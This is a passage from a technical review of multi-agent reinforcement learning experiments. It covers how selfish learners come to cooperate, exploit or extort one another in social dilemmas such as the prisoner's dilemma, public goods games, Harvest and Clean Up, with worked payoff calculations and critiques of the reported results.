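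Zheng and colleagues find that whether two Q-learners cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma depends on their patience and learning rate. Their game pays each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one defects, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets −0.2. Learners that are patient and have a low learning rate, so that they keep most of their past experience, cooperate at a high rate. Learners that have a low learning rate but are short-sighted cooperate less. With other combinations of patience and learning rate, they always defect.

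As in Sheng and colleagues' game, the cooperation rate here equals the average payoff. The two learners earn nearly the same, except near the boundaries between these regions, where one earns visibly more. So when selfish learning fails, both learners usually lose.

The successful pairs use win-stay, lose-shift, a rule by which a player repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Suppose one of two cooperating players defects by accident. The defector receives 1.2 and defects again, while its partner receives −0.2 and switches to defection. Both then receive 0, both switch, and cooperation resumes. This recovery works only if each player can rely on the other to follow the rule, which is difficult when learners keep overwriting what they have learned.

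### Exploration and memory in groups of five

In *Emergence of Cooperation in N-Person Dilemmas through Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Barbosa, Reali Costa and colleagues tested larger groups in the public goods game, with a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 2. They recorded only cooperation, but each contribution raises the group's total payoff by 1, so the total for a group of five equals its number of contributors.

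Each player learned for 20,000 rounds in a group of five. The researchers then took one player from each of five such groups and had these five play together for 1,000 rounds without further learning. They measured cooperation over the last 100 rounds and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

The basic player used an algorithm closely related to Q-learning. It remembered its own last move and what most of the others had done, and it explored in one round out of 1,000. These players contributed 35% of the time, for an average total of 1.75 out of 5. Players cooperated more when they explored less, with cooperation ranging from under 10% to almost 80% depending on the exploration rate.

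Part of that increase may occur because players fail to learn. At an exploration rate of 0.0001, a player explores about twice in 20,000 rounds. Players with this rate changed strategy less than twice on average, compared with 105 times at a rate of 0.01. A group may therefore keep cooperating because no player has discovered that defecting gives a higher payoff.

The best result, which is harder to dismiss in this way, came from actor-critic learners that knew exactly how many players had contributed. They reached 80% cooperation, for a total of about 4, and changed strategy about 25 times. But among epsilon-greedy learners, those that knew the exact number cooperated less than those that knew only what the majority had done.

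The actor-critic learners ended up contributing with these average probabilities:

| Contributors in the last round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the player was one of them | – | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| If it was not | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | – |

The group settles when four players contribute and one does not, because all five then almost always repeat their moves. The free rider earns 1.6 per round and the others earn 0.6 each. If the free rider contributed too, everyone would earn 1. The cooperation rate of 80% does not show that one learner is exploiting the other four.

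The four keep contributing because if one of them stops, cooperation soon collapses, which leaves them worse off. Once nobody contributes, each player contributes again with probability 0.58, which gives the group roughly a one-in-four chance of having exactly four contributors. Barbosa and colleagues call this a recovery mechanism. Tit-for-tat played little part in it, and among the simpler learners, groups with more tit-for-tat players cooperated less. Larger groups also cooperated less, whichever kind of player they contained.

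### How many neighbours to observe

In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (August 2026), Ku, Ou and colleagues examined the effect of information in a much larger population. They placed 2,500 Q-learners on a grid and gave each between 1 and 12 neighbours. A player made the same move towards all its neighbours and knew how many of them had cooperated in the previous round. Two cooperators got 1 each, and two defectors got 0 each. When only one player defected, the defector got 1.1 and the cooperator got −0.1. The researchers recorded only cooperation, but the average payoff on the grid should be close to the cooperation rate.

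Players cooperated most when they had three neighbours. They cooperated for about 6 rounds at a time and defected for about 15, which implies they cooperated in somewhat under a third of rounds. With one neighbour, they cooperated only when they explored. With 12, they typically cooperated for a single round before defecting again, and they changed their move in 14% of rounds, which implies they cooperated in about 7% of rounds.

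Ku and colleagues attribute the decline in larger neighbourhoods to an overload of information. A player with 12 neighbours needs 13 rows in its table, and it encounters highly cooperative neighbourhoods too rarely to learn reliable values for their rows. In support of this explanation, a higher learning rate increased cooperation in large neighbourhoods, where experience was scarce, and reduced it in small ones.

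However, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of information, because a player's neighbours are also its partners. With 12 neighbours, one defection changes only one of the 12 actions each neighbour sees, so retaliation is weaker for the same reason as in group tit-for-tat. To separate the two effects, players would have to observe a different number of others than they play with. Patience mattered more than either effect. At γ = 0.7 or below, players almost never cooperated, regardless of how many neighbours they had.

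The researchers also tried a network in which most players had few connections and a few hubs had very many. All the players learned in the same way, but cooperation was highest among those with four neighbours, while the hubs almost always defected. The hubs exploited the less connected players, getting 1.1 from each game with a cooperator, who lost 0.1.

### Random fluctuations and a changing environment

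Two learners with identical settings can learn different behavior, because each update depends on what the other player happens to do. Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn reported in 2023 that the resulting fluctuations in learning help pairs of Q-learners to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, the fluctuations roughly doubled the final cooperation rate, to as much as 80%, for learners that were patient, explored little and learned slowly. But cooperation could take a very long time to emerge.

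The kind of randomness seems to matter. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which random changes to payoffs increased cooperation if they included occasional very large jumps, but not if they followed a bell curve.

In *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and Chen derived equations that separate the systematic part of learning from the random part. As the learning rate falls, the random part shrinks faster than the systematic part, and at a rate of 0.001 their simulation runs were nearly identical. Their 100 learners still came to cooperate fully, because defecting damaged the environment.

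Each pair of neighbours played in either a rich state or a poor one. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raised its partner's by 5 in the rich state or 1.2 in the poor one. The next round was rich with probability 0.8 if both cooperated and 0.3 otherwise. The learners knew only which state they were in, so they could not retaliate against a defector.

If a learner's partner always cooperates, defecting saves the learner 0.5 now but lowers the probability of a rich next round from 0.8 to 0.3. Mutual cooperation yields 4.5 in the rich state and 0.7 in the poor one, so defecting reduces the learner's expected payoff in the next round by 1.9, or 1.52 after discounting at γ = 0.8. Cooperation did not emerge when both states had a benefit of 1.2. Geng and colleagues recorded cooperation but not payoffs. Their payoff values imply an average of 3.74 per player per game under full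 cooperation and 0 under full defection.

### Penalties

Players can also punish each other directly. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien added penalties to a public goods game with 32, 64 or 128 independent Q-learners. In every round, the program paired the players at random, and each player chose whether to contribute and which move to penalise in its partner. If the partner made that move, it paid the player a fine.

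Cooperation rose above 90% in all three group sizes with fines, but stayed low and unstable without them. Larger fines produced more cooperation. The researchers also recorded total reward, but the totals they plot are far larger than their stated payoffs allow, so the cooperation rates are more reliable.

Fines did not reduce the group's total payoff, because whatever one player lost, another gained. The total therefore excludes the loss that made harsh punishment wasteful in Han and colleagues' models. This design also gives players a reason to punish. If punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, each player would rather leave it to the others, which creates a second social dilemma.

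Paying the punisher also gives players a reason to punish cooperation. In the group of 64 with a fine of 160, about 50 players contributed and punished defection, about 10 contributed and punished contribution, and about 4 defected and punished contribution. A contributor had more than a one-in-five chance of losing 160 in any round. These fines did not change the total payoff, because other players collected them.

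These numbers also suggest that the group had not reached an equilibrium. A player that penalised defection collected a fine only about 6% of the time, because few defectors were left. It would have collected one about 94% of the time by penalising contribution instead. If many players had made this switch, contributing would have become much less attractive. In the two-player version, Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium and suggest that learning may have settled because the players gradually stopped exploring. The same may be true of the large groups.

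### Choosing a partner

Partner choice can discourage defection without fines. The Q-learners that always defected in random pairs learned to cooperate when they could choose whom to play. As in Tennant and colleagues' populations, each player saw everyone's last move and picked a partner for one round, with the same payoffs. The partner could not refuse. The players received only their payoffs from the game, with no added reward for being chosen or for cooperating.

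At first, nearly all the players learned to defect. After about 2,500 episodes, they had become better at finding cooperators to exploit. Even this exploitation raised the group's payoff, since a defector and a cooperator earn a total of 4 in a game, while two defectors earn only 2. From about 5,000 episodes on, more players learned to defect against partners who had defected, and exploitation declined. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation and the group's total reward was at its highest.

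Most players ended up using tit-for-tat, but it did not always earn the most. In the third phase, when inequality was greatest, players that always cooperated earned the most and those that always defected earned the least. A tit-for-tat player that punished a defector had a defection on its own record, so others were less likely to choose it in the next round. Unconditional cooperators avoided this penalty and still benefited when others punished defectors.

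The payoffs also helped cooperation because no outcome gave a reward below 0, so being chosen more often could never reduce a player's total reward, even if the partner defected. If an exploited cooperator lost points, attracting partners would be riskier. Cooperation also required a moderate amount of exploration. More exploration moved the population through the early phases faster but left it less cooperative. With too little, the players had not learned to cooperate even after twice as many episodes.

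### Anticipating what others will learn

Unlike independent learners, agents that use opponent-shaping methods take into account how their own behaviour affects what the others learn. The first well-known example is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018.

Let J(φ, ψ) be a learner's expected payoff when it uses policy φ and its partner uses ψ. An ordinary policy-gradient learner changes φ in the direction that increases J while treating ψ as fixed. LOLA assumes that the partner is about to take a learning step of its own, and maximises

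J(φ, ψ + Δψ), where Δψ = η × (gradient of the partner's payoff with respect to ψ)

Here η is the size of the partner's step. Since the partner's payoff depends on φ, so does Δψ. The gradient therefore gains an extra term, which measures how a change in φ affects the learner's payoff by altering what the partner learns.

Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1. The partner cooperates in 20% of rounds, whatever the learner does. The learner cooperates 60% of the time after the partner cooperates and never after it defects. It therefore cooperates in 12% of rounds and earns an average of 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14 per round. Raising the 60% to 70% would reduce this to 0.13, so following the ordinary gradient makes the learner reciprocate less.

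But the partner gains more from cooperating when the learner reciprocates more. If η is 0.5, the partner's next step raises its cooperation rate to 25% when the learner reciprocates 60% of the time, and to 30% when the learner reciprocates 70% of the time. After that step, the learner earns 0.175 in the first case and 0.195 in the second. LOLA therefore raises the learner's rate of reciprocation. The learner still optimizes only its own payoff, but it calculates that payoff after the partner's next learning step.

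To make this calculation, LOLA needs to know the partner's policy and assume how the partner learns. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removes these requirements. The agent plays a series of games against a partner that keeps learning, and it updates its own policy only at the end of the series. It can observe all the earlier games and is trained to maximize its total reward over the series. If an early move teaches the partner to cooperate, the agent's later rewards rise, so an ordinary policy gradient can reinforce that move.

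One difficulty is that the partner learns from a batch of games played in parallel, so a single move only slightly affects what it learns. The new method adds up these small effects across the batch. An earlier method gave too much weight to rewards from the current game, and a group trained with it ended up defecting.

### Shaping and extortion

Influencing what a partner learns does not necessarily lead to mutual cooperation. When Meulemans and colleagues paired a learning-aware agent with a naive learner, one that ignores its effect on others' learning, the learning-aware agent learned extortion, getting its partner to cooperate more than it did itself. In one experiment, it encouraged its partner to cooperate in the early games and exploited that cooperation towards the end.

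In their game, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If a naive learner has learned to cooperate all the time and the extortioner cooperates in three rounds out of four, the extortioner averages 1.25 per round and the naive learner 0.5. Both earn more than under mutual defection, and their total is 1.75 instead of 0. This still counts as exploitation, because each would earn 1 if the extortioner always cooperated.

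Two agents that had learned to extort naive partners became cooperative when they met. Each rewarded the other for cooperating, and neither gave in to extortion as a naive learner would. But learning-aware agents that trained only with each other from the start ended up in mutual defection. Cooperation emerged in mixed groups, where naive partners taught the agents to extort and learning-aware partners pushed them from extortion to cooperation.

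This also explains why LOLA's results depend on how far it looks ahead. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, each treated the other as a naive learner that it could extort, and both earned little. A naive learner trained against one of these extortionate policies ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that even standard independent learners can learn to cooperate if they train with varied partners. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas and could adapt to a partner within a single game. Half of the games were against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, and the agents weren't told which. Agents trained with an ordinary actor-critic method learned to cooperate with each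 other.

Agents ended in mutual defection if they trained only with another learner, or if they were given information about the partner's identity or strategy at the start of each game. An agent that has to work out whom it is facing learns to adapt during the game, which lets a partner influence it. As in the previous experiments, agents first learned to extort such partners, and pairs of extortioners then became cooperative. This experiment involved only two players at a time, as did *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which applies shaping to language models.

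### Shaping in larger groups

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested shaping in groups of three to five players and recorded the total payoff. It compared naive learners with LOLA and with SHAPER, which, like Meulemans and colleagues' agent, learns from a long series of games against learning partners. Each series had 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds.

A single SHAPER agent among naive learners generally raised the total payoff and outperformed LOLA in most games. It also exploited its partners in every three-player game. Its advantage over naive learning shrank as groups grew, and neither shaping method reliably improved the total in the larger groups.

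The shaper's declining ability to bring about cooperation is more striking because cooperation became more valuable as the group grew. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers every other player's by 2, so the others' combined loss rises from 4 in a group of three to 8 in a group of five. The trend is less clear in a game that yields a benefit only if enough players contribute. Groups of four and five both need three contributors, so players choosing at random succeed 31% of the time in the smaller group and 50% in the larger one.

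The effect of adding more shapers depended on the game:

| Game | What cooperation requires | Effect of more shapers on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each additional cooperator helps | Best with about a third of the group; lower when they are the majority |
| Snowdrift | One player clears the road for all | Higher |
| Tragedy of the commons | Enough players pay for a shared benefit | No general improvement |
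| Stag Hunt | About half the group or more must join the hunt | No general improvement |

In Snowdrift, extra shapers made it easier to leave the work of clearing the road to a naive learner. This was exploitative, but the total payoff rose because the road got cleared. In the prisoner's dilemma, when shapers were the majority, they exploited the naive learners so heavily that the total payoff fell. In the last two games, two shapers in a group of three coordinated, with one cooperating and the other defecting. Larger groups failed to coordinate, even though the researchers had selected the shapers as teams, which should have made coordination easier than among agents trained separately.

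These results fit a wider pattern reported in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, in which cooperation is harder to establish in large groups and few of the known mechanisms work well at scale.

Duque and colleagues report better results for up to ten agents in a simulated economy where companies can spend money on reducing climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. They used Advantage Alignment, a simpler form of shaping based on whether an action turns out better or worse than expected. It builds a kind of reciprocity into the learning rule by favouring actions that benefit the others when things have been going better than expected for an agent, and actions that harm them when things have been going worse.

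These agents produced more total wealth than ordinary learners and spread investment more evenly among companies. They also outperformed ordinary learners that were rewarded for the group's total. Those learners did poorly once there were more than four agents. Duque and colleagues suspect that the shared reward made it too hard to tell which of each agent's actions had helped.

The experiment is weaker evidence about selfishness than it may seem. In the original simulation, prosocial incentives made hardly any difference, so the researchers made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective to create a dilemma. The ordinary learners then spent more on protection than the Advantage Alignment agents but achieved no lower climate risk. Their spending was wasteful and badly timed, whereas selfish players in a public goods game contribute too little.

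The Advantage Alignment agents also shared policies, with one for all companies and another for all investors, so no company could learn to free-ride while the others kept paying. Sharing cannot explain the whole advantage, since it made ordinary learners do worse. But the result may not hold for agents that different owners train separately.

Such owners would face a strategic choice about which learning algorithm to use. In Souly and colleagues' three-player games, an owner whose agent meets naive learners does better by using a shaper, but if most owners do the same, the group's total can fall. Jesse Clifton and Maxime Riché proposed a standard for this situation called a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium, a set of learning algorithms that produces the best result by some measure of total welfare and in which no owner would gain by switching to a different algorithm. They designed a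 learner for two-player games that follows a cooperative training schedule and punishes a partner whose behaviour suggests that it is training for something else. In a larger group, the learner would also have to identify which player had departed from the schedule and find a way to punish only that player.

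## Experiments in simulated worlds with shared resources

An agent in a simulated world cooperates or defects through hundreds of small moves, such as steps, turns and shots of a beam. It has to learn both which strategy to follow and how to carry it out, and the other agents can respond before it has finished. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) named these games sequential social dilemmas in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*.

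Delayed harm makes selfishness hard to tell from short-sightedness. Suppose that eating an apple earns 1 point now but prevents three apples from growing 100 steps later. For a lone agent with γ = 0.99, those three apples are worth 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1.10, so it should leave the apple. In a group of five that would share the later apples equally, the agent loses 0.22 by eating, so it should eat. If γ is 0.98, the three apples are worth 0.40, and the agent should eat even when it is alone. An agent that has not learned that eating causes the later shortage will eat whatever its γ. An observer would see the same bare patch whenever the apple is eaten, although only the group of five faces a social dilemma.

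### Gathering, Harvest and Clean Up

The three best-known games take place on a grid seen from above, usually in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only part of the grid and earns 1 point per apple.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples that reappear a fixed time after someone takes them. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The agents cannot damage the supply by collecting too many apples.

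In Harvest, by contrast, the agents can destroy the supply, since a patch they strip bare never grows back. To preserve the supply, they have to leave some apples unpicked even when they can reach them, but a neighbour may then take those apples.

Clean Up requires work instead of restraint. Apples grow in an orchard on one side of the map, and waste builds up in a river on the other. The dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. Each episode starts just above that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the cleaner has to leave the orchard while the others stay and eat.

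### Scarcity, collapse and recovery

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent Q-learners, which used neural networks in place of tables, for 40 million steps in Gathering. They varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when tagged agents stayed out longer. When learning changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

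The researchers then took aggressive policies from the harsh settings and peaceful ones from the generous settings, and played them against each other. The payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma in which aggression was the selfish move. Leibo and colleagues' definition includes the usual requirement that a pair earns most when both cooperate, so aggression lowers the pair's total whether one agent or both are aggressive.

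Perolat and colleagues studied a larger group of independent Q-learners in the version of Harvest where agents can remove each other with a beam. At first the agents wandered at random and the apples stayed plentiful. For about 900 episodes they got better at finding apples, and they stopped firing the beam because it didn't benefit them. Then they began harvesting so fast that the apples ran out halfway through an episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

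Recovery began at around episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, the agents learned to protect their own harvest by using the beam to remove a competitor, and they later did so even when apples were more abundant. These removals reduced the pressure on the apples, and the group's total eventually rose slightly above its starting level, although the agents never learned to hold back together. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

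In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It learned to guard a small territory, harvested there without exhausting it, and earned more than the others, who generally stripped the rest of the map. This comparison doesn't establish that the guard exploited the others, because it kept apples from them but also preserved a patch that they would probably have destroyed. Measuring any harm would require replacing the guard with an agent that had no beam and seeing what the other eleven earned.

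### Agents that dislike inequality

In 2018, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried to prevent the collapse by changing what agents learn from. Their agents still earned points for apples, but each adjusted its points before learning:

adjusted reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which it is ahead of others)

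The α term, a simple model of envy, averages how far all the other agents are ahead, counting any that aren't ahead as zero. The β term, a simple model of guilt, does the same for how far they are behind. The comparison uses a running total of each agent's recent rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade, because agents rarely eat at the same moment. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At those values, an agent 4 points ahead of everyone else loses 0.2 per step, and one 4 points behind everyone else loses 20.

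Groups of five ordinary actor-critic learners did badly in both Clean Up and Harvest. In Clean Up, giving all five agents guilt solved much of the problem, as two of them then regularly cleaned the river and the group collected far more apples. Envy did not help, since resenting the agents that eat the apples gives an agent no direct reason to clean.

In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent among five could make the harvest sustainable by firing its beam at those who took too much. In these games, each hit takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, a total loss equal to the value of 51 apples. These losses cancelled much of the group's gain. Counting only the apples eaten would make the envious groups look much more successful than their total payoff does.

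### Testing agents among strangers

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents with guilt are easy to exploit. Cooperation in Clean Up depended on the whole group having the same trait, and training and testing the same agents together does not show how they would perform with other agents.

Melting Pot, the test suite mentioned in the first section, addresses this problem. For each game, its designers train a set of background players, some with special rewards that produce a particular kind of behaviour, and then freeze their policies. A developer trains agents on the same game without access to the background players. In the test, the developer's agents play alongside the background players, as the majority in some scenarios and as the minority in others. The score is the tested agents' average payoff.

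This score can reward exploitation, because the background players' payoffs don't count. The N-player prisoner's dilemma with five players shows how. Suppose that every background player always cooperates:

| Tested agents | Score if they cooperate | Score if they defect | Group total if they cooperate | Group total if they defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 12.5 |
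| 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 8 |

One or two tested agents get a higher score by defecting. Three get the same score whether they defect or cooperate, although defecting lowers the group's total by 4.5. Defecting lowers the tested agents' score only when they make up most of the group, because they then bear enough of the damage themselves.

Scenarios with retaliating background players penalise indiscriminate defection. An agent could still score well across the suite by cooperating with players who retaliate and exploiting those who don't. In a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot, several entries outscored the standard baselines, but their scores do not show whether the background players gained or lost. Every test already generates the background players' average payoff, so reporting it would show which happened.

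### Rewarding agents for what others receive

If selfish rewards cause the poor results, changing only the rewards should improve them. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* with pairs of actor-critic learners in a difficult version of Clean Up, where attempts to clean fail half the time. They trained ten pairs with each kind of reward.

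Their own proposal combines concern for the other agent with a preference for equality. Each agent values an outcome at

(0.3 × own return^0.2 + 0.7 × other's return^0.2)^5

where a return is the discounted sum of future rewards. If both returns are 100, both agents value the outcome at 100. If one agent gets 180 and the other 20, the total is the same, but the richer agent values the outcome at only 43 and the poorer one at 102. The agent that eats most of the apples therefore has the stronger reason to change its behaviour.

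| What each agent learns from | Total points per step | Equality | Pairs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| The pair's average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Own reward with envy and guilt | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism with fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

The equality scores indicate roughly how each pair divided its reward. Over 1,000 steps, a selfish pair earned about 120 points, split roughly 100 to 20. Pairs that learned from their average reward earned about 180, split roughly 175 to 5, so the poorer agent did worse than under selfish learning. With altruism and fairness, the split was about 190 to 120, so even the poorer agent earned more than the richer agent in a selfish pair.

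Such rewards usually require each agent to know what the others receive. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes that requirement. Each agent trains a model of its own reward and applies it to what it observes of the others, which in effect estimates what it would have earned in their place. The table compares some of the paper's learners, with five agents in Clean Up and seven in Harvest. Nash welfare here is close to the geometric mean of the agents' payoffs.

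| What each agent takes into account | Clean Up: total | Nash welfare | Poorest agent | Harvest: total | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own reward | 248 | 37 | 5 | 211 | 30 | 28 |
| Others' actual rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 | 657 | 6 | 1 |
| Others' estimated rewards | 1,286 | 214 | 83 | 416 | 36 | 9 |
| Inequality in actual rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 | −1,935 | 0 | −771 |
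| Inequality in estimated rewards | 1,353 | 270 | 252 | 271 | 15 | 0 |

Changing the reward raised the total sixfold in Clean Up, which is strong evidence that selfish incentives had kept it low. But the learners with the highest total in the table have the second-lowest Nash welfare in that game. They split into eaters and cleaners. The two agents that earned the least did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing.

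In Harvest, whether concern for others helped depends on which of the two measures is used. Agents that valued the others' actual rewards tripled the selfish group's total, but one agent collected about 560 of the 657 points. The other six averaged about 16 each, compared with 30 in the selfish group. This happened even though no agent had a selfish reward, because a reward that values everyone's points does not penalise one agent for collecting nearly all of them.

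The agents in the group with the most even division in Clean Up were averse to inequality, used estimated rewards, and took into account what each agent could expect to earn soon. An agent that has just cleaned the river has few points, but apples are about to grow for it. Agents that compared only points already earned would consider themselves far ahead of the cleaner and might stop eating. Mohamed and colleagues think this is why inequality aversion worked less well with actual rewards, where the agents compared only past earnings.

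Aversion to inequality also failed badly in Harvest. With actual rewards, agents in some groups fired at each other so much that the average total fell to −1,935. Hughes and colleagues had found that envy could protect the apples but led to heavy fines. In this larger group, the fines far exceeded the most the apples could have been worth.

### When agents learn only where to move

An agent can harm a group without choosing between cooperation and defection. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), 448 cooperators and 192 defectors live on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators always produce a shared resource, defectors never do, and both consume it. Agents cannot change type, and they learn only whether to stay where they are or move one patch to the left or right.

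An agent's payoff per unit of time depends on the resource level φ on its patch and the number n of agents there, including itself:

cooperator: 7φ − 1 − n/20

defector: 6φ − n/20

The 1 is the payoff a cooperator gives up to produce, and n/20 is the payoff lost to crowding. When the agents are spread evenly, each patch holds ten and φ is about 0.70, so a cooperator earns 3.39 and a defector 3.69.

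Each learner has its own Q-table and observes roughly how much resource and how many agents are on its own patch and the two next to it. It makes about 80,000 decisions over 200 training episodes. The researchers then freeze the Q-tables and measure payoffs. The table shows averages over ten runs, and welfare is the sum of all 640 payoffs.

| Who learns | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Welfare |
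|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 3.38 | 3.56 | 2,199 |
| Only defectors | 3.36 | 3.65 | 2,205 |
| Only cooperators | 3.23 | 1.62 | 1,759 |
| Both | 3.00 | 3.30 | 1,977 |

When only defectors learn, they spread out more evenly. They gain slightly, the cooperators lose slightly, and welfare barely changes. When only cooperators learn, both types do worse than under random movement. Each cooperator loses 0.15 and each defector loses 1.94. The defectors, who still move at random, bear about 85% of the total loss. Both types also do worse when both learn, so the cooperators' learning hurts both types whether or not the defectors learn.

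The loss comes from clustering. Cooperators learn to move towards richer patches, and because they produce the resource themselves, their arrival makes those patches richer and attracts more cooperators. This hardly changes the total amount of resource, since each cooperator produces the same amount wherever it goes, but it increases crowding. The total crowding penalty for 40 agents is 20 when they are split evenly across four patches and 80 when they are all on one. When only cooperators learned, the benefit from the resource rose by 68 and the crowding penalty rose by 506.

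Zhang and Zhao confirmed that resource-seeking caused the clusters and the loss of welfare. They summarised the cooperators' learned behaviour in a simple rule, which reproduced both. When they altered the rule so that cooperators were equally likely to move towards or away from a richer patch, the clusters disappeared and welfare returned to 2,199.

#### What the defectors' learning does

Welfare is higher when both types learn than when only cooperators do, which makes it look as if the defectors' learning helps the group. Zhang and Zhao separated two effects by taking cooperators that had trained alongside learning defectors and pairing them with defectors that moved at random:

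| Cooperators trained with | Defectors in the test | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random defectors | Random | 3.23 | 1.62 | 1,759 |
| Learning defectors | Random | 3.49 | 2.39 | 2,022 |
| Learning defectors | Learned | 3.00 | 3.30 | 1,977 |

The first two rows differ only in how the cooperators trained. Those that trained with learning defectors formed weaker clusters, which raised welfare by about 260. The last two rows have the same cooperators and differ only in how the defectors behave. Defectors that use what they have learned gain 0.91 each (about 175 altogether) compared with defectors that move at random, and the cooperators lose 0.49 each (about 220 altogether), so the learned defectors do exploit the cooperators here. Total welfare falls by 45, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

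The benefit also depends on training the two types together. When Zhang and Zhao combined the learned defectors with cooperators that had trained among random ones, the clusters became much denser and welfare fell to 883.

Whenever cooperators learned, average welfare was lower than under random movement, by 74 to 1,417 depending on the learning rates. The largest losses occurred when cooperators learned quickly and defectors slowly. At some of these rates, most cooperators came to prefer the same direction, and the clusters travelled around the ring as bands.

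#### Charging for crowding

An agent that joins a patch takes its own crowding cost into account, but not the cost it adds for the agents already there. Zhang and Zhao therefore subtracted a toll equal to that added cost, (n − 1)/20, from the learning reward. They left the toll out when they measured welfare.

When both types learned, the toll raised welfare from 1,977 to 2,203, slightly above random movement. When only cooperators learned, it raised welfare from 1,759 to 2,038, recovering about 63% of the loss. Each cooperator then earned 3.59, more than under random movement, but each defector earned 2.24, still far less than its original 3.56. The toll turned a loss for both types into a gain for the cooperators at the defectors' expense. The toll covers only crowding, and the cooperators still carried the resource away from the defectors whenever they moved.

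### Selfish incentives or poor learning?

A group of selfish learners can do badly either because each agent has learned what is best for itself or because the agents have failed to learn this. The second happened in the mushroom game that Willis and colleagues tested, where the agents that looked selfish would have earned more by changing which mushrooms they ate. Better training should raise the agents' own payoffs in such cases, even if their rewards stay selfish. When the problem is the agents' incentives, better learning will not help the group and may harm it, but rewarding agents for the group's payoff should help.

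Escape Room, another game that Mohamed and colleagues used, shows how the same score can have either cause. Five agents are in a room whose door opens if at least three of them pull a lever at the same time. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point, and each agent waiting at the open door receives 10. The best possible total is 17, but selfish learners ended up at about 0. They had learned correctly, since pulling the lever only benefits other agents. Agents that also valued the others' actual rewards reached 17 in every run. One group that valued the others' estimated rewards also stayed at 0, because these agents never saw anyone go through the open door and so their reward models never learned that it was worth anything.

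#### Evidence for incentives

The payoffs in Zhang and Zhao's simulations suggest that the cooperators were following their own interests. When only cooperators learned, the defectors moved at random and averaged 1.62. A cooperator never earns more than a defector on the same patch, so a single cooperator that went back to moving at random would have averaged at most about 1.62, half of the 3.23 it earned by joining the clusters. All the cooperators would have been better off if they had all moved at random, but none could gain by doing so alone. When both types learned at the same rate, welfare fell with longer training, to 1,587 by episodes 1,400 to 1,600.

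Leibo and colleagues also found that agents with larger neural networks fired at rivals more often in Gathering, probably because hitting a moving target takes skill. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and both earn a reward if they are close to it when one of them catches it. Larger networks led to more cooperation in this game, since hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Greater learning ability can therefore help or harm the group, depending on whether cooperation or aggression is harder to learn.

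Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map, and it learned to harvest almost optimally without exhausting the apples. The algorithm could evidently learn restraint when one agent bore all the consequences of overharvesting. This doesn't completely rule out a learning problem in the group, where other agents' actions make it harder for each agent to connect its own harvest with a later shortage.

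#### Evidence for poor learning

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, pairs of agents that learned from the average of their two rewards had no selfish incentive, yet they earned only 0.18 points per step. Pairs with altruism and fairness earned 0.31 in the same game. The average-reward pairs would have increased their own reward by behaving the same way, so their shortfall was a failure of learning. One agent in each of these pairs never learned to clean, possibly because a shared reward makes it hard to tell what an agent's own work adds, as Duque and colleagues suspected in their simulated economy.

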